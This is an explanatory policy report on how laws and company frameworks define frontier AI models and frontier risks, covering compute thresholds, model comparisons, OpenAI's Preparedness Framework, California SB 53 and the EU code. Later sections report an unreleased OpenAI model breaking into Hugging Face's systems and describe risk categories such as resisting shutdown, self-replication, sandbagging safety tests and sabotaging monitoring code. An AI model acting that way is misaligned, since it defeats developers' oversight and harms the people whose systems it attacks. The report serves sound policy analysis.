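A fixed compute threshold gradually stops matching the level of capability it was meant to capture. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance each year, as the UK government estimated in 2023, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2024 would take a quarter as much compute in 2026. After about three years and four months, it would take less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

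A developer can also start from a model that is already capable. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of a larger model's answers would take about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the American threshold. The smaller model could keep much of the skill in the areas that the answers covered, though it would not match the larger model at everything. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) lists other methods with similar effects, including pruning, which removes the parameters that contribute least, and quantization, which stores each parameter with less precision.

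The state laws may cover some of these methods better than others. A pruned or quantized model is a modified version of the original, so the original's training compute arguably still counts. A distilled model can be a new model, and nothing in the definitions clearly adds the larger model's compute to its total. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the March amendment removed that provision, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. If the concern is that a cheap model can pass on dangerous knowledge, the amendment weakened the law. In the EU, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is still a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, according to Technology's Legal Edge, though that alone does not make it one with systemic risk.

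Training compute also leaves out the computation that a model uses after training. Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which often improves their results. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, but the model's training compute is the same. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much computation their users have them use on each question.

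These problems need more than one remedy. Lowering the training compute threshold would cover more of the efficient and distilled models, but also many harmless ones. No training threshold, however low, would measure the compute a model uses to answer a question.

### The number of models above each threshold

Fixed thresholds can also cover too much. When Biden's order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation, which thinks the number never had a strong technical basis.

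*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites Epoch AI's counts and projections. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations of training compute, but probably only a handful had passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would be above 10²⁶ by 2027. By 2030, it projected 239 above 10²⁶ and 357 above 10²⁵. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring still put the number above 10²⁶ at a handful, which may be too low because many companies keep their training compute secret.

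The American training compute threshold is ten times the European one. Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, a rate at which it grows tenfold in about 17 months. If projections are right, two thirds of the models above the EU's threshold will also be above the American one by 2030.

The growing number of models above the thresholds is a reason to raise them, while more efficient training is a reason to lower them. If "frontier" is defined relative to other models, a threshold that covers 239 models is far too low. If it is defined by danger, the number of other models doesn't matter, because they don't make a model trained with 10²⁶ operations any safer, and algorithmic progress is a reason to look at models below the threshold as well. SB 53 contains both ideas. It was meant to regulate the most advanced systems without burdening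 smaller companies, but a model that has crossed 10²⁶ remains a frontier model under the law however far it falls behind.

Counting models also overstates how many companies the laws affect. A developer may release a dozen models above the threshold, but SB 53 requires only one safety framework for all of them. If the 239 models belong to 20 companies, the law is still fairly narrow. The American revenue test would exclude some of those companies from the strictest duties.

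### Regulating companies instead of models

All three states sort developers by revenue, but only those that have passed the compute test. A more radical approach would regulate any AI developer above a certain size, regardless of how it trained a particular model.

There is a good case for regulating the company rather than the individual model. Many of SB 53's duties concern how a company behaves, such as protecting unreleased models from theft, managing the risks of using them internally, setting up internal oversight and giving staff a way to report concerns. A large company with several powerful models just below 10²⁶ operations would need these precautions as much as one with a single model just above. If the law regulated the company, its duties also wouldn't depend on a training method that might be out of date within a year or two. Revenue is relatively easy to verify because companies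 already have to keep accounts, whereas outsiders often have to guess at training compute.

A revenue threshold also protects small organisations. A university laboratory or young company may have little money for lawyers and compliance staff, even if it has enough computing power for one large training run.

A company's sales are a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations before selling anything. Under the state laws it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. If its sales reach $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028, when its model might already have been on the market for a year. New York's earlier compute-based test for large developers was better suited to companies like this, which spend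 heavily before they earn much.

A threshold based only on revenue would also include the wrong companies, such as a supermarket chain that trained a small model to forecast demand but might earn far more than most AI start-ups. A law would need some measure of AI activity, such as spending on research or compute, to exclude them. Spending would be a better measure than sales, but regulators would have to decide which costs counted and inspect accounts that private companies don't normally publish.

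A company-based rule would also miss a small developer that made a dangerous model cheaply, a possibility California's legislature acknowledged in its findings. Company-based rules are therefore more useful alongside rules about models than in place of them. California has not yet settled how to combine the two, and Ziosi lists which companies the law should cover among the state's open design choices.

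### Compute as a first filter

Most of these objections are weaker if the threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. Sexton calls training compute a workable proxy for the frontier but argues that definitions should become more flexible and focus on capabilities. A threshold used this way has to reduce thousands of models to a number that regulators and developers can realistically examine, early enough for the examination to be useful. It doesn't have to identify which models are dangerous.

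The EU comes closest to using compute as an initial filter, because developers can contest the classification of a model above the threshold and the Commission can add models below it. The American laws have no equivalent second step, so whether a model counts as frontier depends on whether its training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, regardless of evidence about how capable or dangerous it is.

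The American approach is easier to defend because most of the duties concern transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to publish some information about it, which is a modest burden for a smaller company. Large developers have to do more, especially with Illinois's audits, and the Center for Data Innovation calls the effect of an overly broad definition a "compliance tax". Even so, a company that can pay for a training run of this size can probably afford a safety framework. The more serious weakness is that the reporting rules don't cover a risky model that falls below the threshold.

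The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, to develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would address efficient and distilled models directly. But any definition that depends on testing would come too late for early precautions, such as protecting a model from theft during training. A compute threshold could trigger those precautions, and test results could then determine whether the developer needed to do more.

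California will soon have to consider such a change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes the review of the state's definitions, due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but it is harder to verify while developers keep their figures secret. Requiring them to disclose training compute to the state would largely solve that problem. Capability tests are easier for outsiders to repeat if they have access to the model, but they can't be run before training. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass another act to adopt any new definition.

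## Which AI systems count as frontier

Most well-known models pass some of these tests and fail others. The table applies four tests to ten systems: relative capability (using the UK's "match or exceed" wording), the EU compute threshold, the American compute threshold, and evidence of a dangerous capability. The compute figures are Epoch AI estimates, except the one for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the formula C = 6ND.

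| System | Matches the best models? | Above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP? | Above the American 10²⁶ FLOP? | Known dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Yes in 2023, not now | Probably (2.1 × 10²⁵) | Probably not | None severe enough by July 2023 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | Yes in 2023, not now | Very probably (5.0 × 10²⁵) | Probably not | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Close at release, not now | No (3.3 × 10²⁴) | No | Unknown |
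| Grok 3 (February 2025) | Close at release, not now | Yes (4.6 × 10²⁶) | Yes | Unknown |
| AlphaFold | Not general-purpose | No | No | None known, but possible in later versions |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, in cybersecurity |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, in cybersecurity |
| Gemini 4 (October 2026) | Slightly behind | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, in cybersecurity |
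| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | A few months behind | Unknown, probably yes | Unknown, probably not | Its developer reduced its hacking ability before publishing it |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | A few months behind | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, in cybersecurity |

### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

OpenAI and Google did not disclose how much compute they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Epoch AI estimated it. For GPT-4, it used the training hardware and the length of the training run. For Gemini Ultra, it combined details of Google's hardware with an estimate based on the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI rates both figures as low-precision.

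To estimate training compute from benchmark scores, Epoch AI fits a curve to models whose compute it knows, then finds the amount of compute that corresponds to another model's score. To check the method, Epoch left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by much more. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

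If the estimate for Gemini Ultra is off by up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the true figure is between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Gemini Ultra is therefore very likely to be above the EU threshold and might be slightly above the American one. GPT-4 would fall below the EU threshold if Epoch AI's estimate were more than about twice the true figure.

GPT-4 is now far less capable than the newest models. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models of different ages can be compared. GPT-4 had a record run at the top of this index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and its original version scores 126. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). For comparison, Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points.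 By October 2024 even Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, cheap Anthropic model, scored 128.

GPT-4, the standard example of a frontier model in 2023, therefore stopped being frontier AI under the relative definitions long ago. The EU would still presume that it poses systemic risk, because its training compute hasn't changed, although OpenAI could easily rebut that presumption. The American laws, including California's, would never have covered it unless Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is almost five times too low.

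Other weak models besides GPT-4 are above the EU threshold. Rijo notes in *Explaining frontier model* (2026) that the models Epoch AI had found above it by June 2025 came from 12 developers and included Metabrain, from the oil company Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had passed the threshold.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Grok

DeepSeek-V3 is the opposite case, a strong model below both thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough detail for a direct calculation. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

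C = 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. In an analysis that month, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Ege Erdil showed how R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that an updated R1 from May 2025 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The updated model scores 142 on the ECI, almost the same as o1, which was then five months old. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scores 147. DeepSeek's model fell just short of "match or exceed", but it would have passed the Frontier Model Forum's looser twelve-month test.

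Elon Musk's company xAI used more than a hundred times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1. For Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, Epoch AI has only a speculative estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and scores 147. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out that December, was trained with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and scores 146. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error. If these compute estimates are right, DeepSeek needed less than 1% of xAI's compute to reach the same level five months later. Grok 4 is a frontier model under the American laws and V3.2 is not. The EU's presumption doesn't cover V3.2 either, though the European Commission could still designate it. The Center for Data Innovation warned of this kind of result, in which different rules might apply to models with identical capabilities.

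American models can fall below the American threshold too. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The estimate is speculative, so GPT-5 may have exceeded the American threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did.

### AlphaFold

Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, so AlphaFold is below both thresholds. The usual relative definitions also exclude it because it is a narrow system, though the World Internet Conference's definition may not.

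AlphaFold's users increasingly work with general-purpose models too. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using large language models, for tasks such as literature reviews, writing and coding, almost as much as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold. If a biologist used a leading language model to operate AlphaFold, frontier rules could apply to the language model but not to AlphaFold, which predicts the protein's shape.

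### The leading public models in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the two highest-scoring models on the ECI, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). They also rank first and second on a separate index described in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra leads on scientific research workflows and robotics, while Fable leads on factual knowledge and the hardest physics problems.

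Google's Gemini 4 models are a little behind the leaders. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI in October, when the leaders had 169. Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, where GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it in November. If "match" means equalling the best model overall, Gemini 4 is not frontier AI, and perhaps only Fable 5.2 is. Hardly anyone uses "frontier" so strictly, which is a good reason for the definition to allow some leeway, as the Forum's does.

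Companies' own labels don't settle which models count as frontier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as its "new frontier model" and the cheaper Sol as its model for everyday work. But Sol scores 57 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra had shared first place on the ECI a month earlier. Sol would be a frontier model under the Forum's definition.

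The training compute of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 is unknown. Given Epoch AI's projections, all three models may well exceed both thresholds, but the estimate for GPT-5 shows why it is risky to assume so.

The evidence about their dangerous capabilities is better, at least in cybersecurity. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a model from China's Z.ai, Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built webpages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers ran the experiment offline and could not repeat it with Google's Chrome browser.

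GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, while GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 171. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks below Fable 5.2 in general capability, also scores 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Still, the leading closed models can probably do at least as much damage as GLM-5.3 if someone gets around their safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities separately, which shows differences that a general ranking would hide.

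### The gap between open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. The strongest open-weight model in general use is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. It is also the largest, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them on each token.

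Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), notes that the company did not disclose how many tokens it used to train K3. Because K3 has 104 billion active parameters, training it on about 16 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the EU threshold. Meta used almost that many for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so Moonshot probably crossed the EU threshold. It is much less likely to have used the roughly 160 trillion tokens needed to reach the American threshold, although reinforcement learning adds an unknown amount of compute.

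It is unclear exactly how close K3.1 Pro is to the leaders. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. In December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it at 46 or 47 points on the same index, 11 or 12 behind the leading closed models. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 to about 57 in between, although it was not a new model, so the scale seems to have changed and the two results for K3.1 Pro are not comparable.

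Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models by how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score. The latest figure is two to five months, from a report that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, published on 1 December 2026. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), adds that the leading open models cost about a tenth as much to use as closed ones in some cases.

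Epoch AI's own measurements are similar for general capability, but larger for some particular skills:

| Date of measurement | What Epoch AI compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 8 ECI points |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

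The size of the gap depends on the skill being tested, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks should use the cybersecurity figure. These figures don't show that the gap is growing, because the later tests measured different things.

With a gap of this size, the relative definitions give different results for open-weight models. The UK wording, read strictly, excludes all of them because none matches the best closed models. The best open-weight models qualify under the Forum's twelve-month test with months to spare.

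Under a definition based on danger, the gap is more like a warning period. If it stays at six or seven months in cybersecurity, by the middle of 2027 people will be able to download models that hack as well as today's best. A company can block a customer who misuses a closed model, but it can't recall parameters once people have downloaded them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the parameters. The precaution is sensible, but someone with the parameters and enough computing power could try to train the ability back in.

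### Models used only inside companies

Public rankings can only include models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI's database lists an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind had not released, but gives it no ECI score. A company may use its strongest model for its own programming and research well before it sells access, and it may never sell access.

Relative definitions, which compare a model with its rivals, work poorly for unreleased models. Regulators can't make the comparison if they don't know a model's scores, or even that it exists. If they did know, an unreleased model might raise the standard so far that the best public models no longer met it. A danger-based definition covers unreleased models in principle, but only the developer can test them.

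Compute thresholds work better here because a developer can cross one during training. But California requires public reports only at release, and the EU's rules mainly cover models that companies put on the market. Large developers also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which fills part of this gap.

Developers usually restrict the use of a model before releasing it to the public. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public on 13 October. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has a section on the company's internal use of the models. OpenAI published the card on 17 November, when it released the models, so outsiders could not have used it to check the company's precautions beforehand.

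Rules that applied only after release would also come too late to stop a model from evading control while working on the company's own systems.

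## The tests a harm must meet to count as a frontier risk

Companies and governments treat a handful of harms as frontier risks. One is AI evading human control, and most lists also include large cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The lists are short because a harm must pass a test to be included, and the tests differ. OpenAI uses five criteria. California, New York and Illinois define these risks by the number of casualties or the amount of damage. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should consider a wide range of risks but always assess four of them.

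### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for and which precautions to take. The first version dates from December 2023, and OpenAI added the five criteria in version 2, in April 2025, basing them partly on a similar policy by Meta. A capability becomes a "tracked category" if it creates a risk that meets all five. OpenAI then measures that capability whenever it releases a model the policy covers, and prepares safeguards in advance.

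The risk must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can trace a path from the model to severe harm. For a biological weapon, the path might start with a model that helps someone with basic training grow a dangerous virus and work out why earlier attempts failed. A general worry that a very capable model might do something terrible would not be enough. OpenAI sets no minimum probability, so an unlikely path can still pass. This criterion misses risks whose path nobody has thought of. Anderljung and colleagues based their case for regulating frontier models partly on dangerous abilities that nobody had expected.

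The harm must also be measurable, so OpenAI has to find or build tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. A harm can fail this requirement however severe it is. A nuclear attack would be severe enough, but OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological capabilities among its "research categories", for areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, gives a likely reason. Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the problem by itself. Physical obstacles, such as getting hold of fissile material, also make the threat less plausible for most attackers.

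OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a capability could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety measures for lesser harms. The threshold has no time limit and does not require the deaths to happen in one incident, so by itself it would include a harm that killed 500 people a year for a decade.

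A net new risk is one that people could not bring about without frontier AI. The comparison is with the tools available in about 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and covers who could cause the harm, on what scale and at what cost. For example, a government laboratory could make a biological weapon long before 2021 but a novice could not, so a model that enabled a novice to make one would create a net new risk.

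The fixed date keeps the standard from weakening as new models come out. Suppose a model released in 2025 could already guide a novice through the work, and another with the same ability comes out in 2027. If OpenAI compared the later model with whatever was already on the market, it would find no new risk. But both models are dangerous compared with the tools of 2021.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to confirm that the overall situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

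Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that either people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the process has begun. An explosion at a chemical plant is instantaneous. An epidemic may take months to spread around the world, but it can count as irremediable if there is no vaccine or other effective way to stop it. This test excludes harms that build up slowly enough for society to respond, which is one reason job losses fit the framework poorly.

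This test is the most debatable of the five, because whether a harm can be remedied often depends on politics as well as technology. A government may be able to repair the damage but never do it. OpenAI's criterion concerns feasible measures, and it isn't clear whether a measure counts as feasible if no government is likely to adopt it.

### Tracked categories and thresholds

Three categories meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI has set two capability thresholds for each category, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing way to cause severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it creates a way with no real precedent.

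In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model requires safeguards even during development, because it could cause harm before release.

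OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI chooses which harms to test for, runs most of the tests and judges the results, although it consults outside experts.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

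The framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls and let some training and testing continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned run on hold.

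Meanwhile, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The harm was tiny compared with thousands of deaths, so it would have fallen far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the breach showed that a model could attack a real company before its release. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

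The April 2025 criteria still appear to be in use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card keeps the same three tracked categories. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Astra is also OpenAI's first released model to reach High for self-improvement.

### Research categories and persuasion

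OpenAI has four research categories besides nuclear and radiological capabilities. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running. Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The fourth category is undermining the safeguards placed on the model, for instance by hiding weaknesses in the code that monitors it.

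Some of these abilities matter because they can defeat the precautions against other harms, even though they would not kill anyone directly. For example, if a model pretends not to understand virology, a biological test will give a falsely reassuring result. A list limited to final harms, such as a biological attack, would leave out these abilities. OpenAI therefore requires extra evidence about a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, once the model reaches a High or Critical threshold in any tracked category.

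The first version of the framework also tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical threshold if its messages could make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

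OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that many of the dangers of persuasion need a society-wide response, but did not think this excused the company from preparing for them. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 for an assessment, and its answer recommended making persuasion at least a research category.

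The objection is strong for the extreme ability described in the original threshold. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might persuade an official to start a war or an engineer to disable a safety system. Either could quickly cause thousands of deaths. Ordinary political propaganda fits the criteria less well because its effects usually build up over time and are hard to separate from those of other campaigning. OpenAI could have kept the extreme ability in the framework and dealt with ordinary propaganda elsewhere.

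Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's official list of risks through the OpenAI governance framework, which sets out how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework includes "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It believes monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand, since an influence operation depends on how people use the model and whom they reach.

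OpenAI therefore has two official lists of severe risks. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the governance framework as its way of applying relevant parts of that approach to legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires, except on manipulation, where the law requires more.

### Catastrophic risk in state law

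SB 53 sets a much lower bar for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times as high as California's for casualties, if "thousands" means 2,000 or more, and at least 200 times as high for money. OpenAI counts all economic damage, while California counts damage to property or its loss. If a cyberattack stopped every port in a state for a month, most of the cost would be lost business, which would count towards OpenAI's threshold but probably not towards California's.

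The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm outside these three kinds is not a catastrophic risk under the law, however many people it affects. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from sources other than foundation models. This exclusion is close to OpenAI's "net new" criterion. Both have an advantage over a comparison with rival models, because a company can't defend dangerous instructions by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives them too.

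The words "single incident" exclude harms that are large only in total. Suppose 30 criminal groups each use the same model to attack a different hospital, and two people die in each attack. The model has contributed to 60 deaths, but each incident is far below the threshold of 50. If one autonomous model attacked the same 30 hospitals overnight, a court might well treat the attacks as one incident, because they had a common cause and happened together.

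A practical reason for such a narrow definition is that large developers have to describe in their safety frameworks how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, so they need to know what the term includes. With a list of behaviours and a number, they can work out which scenarios to prepare for. A phrase such as "serious harm to society" would leave much more room for argument.

### The two steps of the EU code

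The EU's test is in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which sets no minimum number of deaths. A code of practice describes how developers can apply the definition, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part for models with systemic risk. Independent experts led the drafting. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

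In the first step, the developer makes a broad list of the risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, harm to the environment and concentration of power. They do not mention employment, but they do include "economic security", under which a developer could reasonably consider mass job losses.

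The developer then decides which of these risks are systemic by checking for three essential characteristics that the code takes from the AI Act. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model.

The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities probably excludes the most risks. Discrimination is a serious risk, for example, but a developer could argue that it is not specific to the most advanced models, because a simple program for sorting job applications can also discriminate. The experts who chaired the drafting asked the Commission to say clearly that the extra duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

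Six other characteristics contribute to the decision without being essential. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it:

- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with the number of people the model reaches
- can happen faster than anyone can respond
- can set off other risks
- is difficult or impossible to reverse
- allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

OpenAI's criteria also include speed and irreversibility, but they require a harm to have one or the other. Under the EU code, a slow and reversible harm can still be systemic.

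The EU code and OpenAI's framework also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI tracks a risk only once it can measure it, while the code adopts the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully because the data are missing or poor. The code's approach is safer when a harm might be enormous but is hard to test for, as with nuclear weapons. OpenAI's approach has a practical advantage, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

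In the second step, the developer adds four risks to its list, whatever it concluded in the first:

- CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For every systemic risk, the developer must write scenarios, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If it isn't, the developer must not release the model until it has reduced the risk. For the four fixed risks, the developer must also define risk levels by what the model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. It can use other criteria for the remaining risks if such levels would be unsuitable.

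A developer must include the four fixed risks and set measurable levels for them. It has to do the same for a risk to economic security only if it decides that the risk is systemic, and a company has little incentive to add to its own duties.

| Harm | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | California SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Included | Always assessed |
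| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Included | Always assessed |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Included if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Partly covered by self-improvement and the research categories | Included | Always assessed |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Not included | Always assessed |
| Threats to economic security | Not a category | Not included | Considered, but not always assessed |

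### Differences between companies

Companies began writing policies like OpenAI's before any law required them. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they typically describe when the company would stop developing a model, how often it will run tests, and how it will make sure the tests bring out a model's full abilities. It also found that each policy takes a distinct approach to managing risk.

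The companies' frameworks differ partly in which harms they cover. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and for automating AI research, but not for cyberattacks, which OpenAI already tracked and Anthropic was still investigating.

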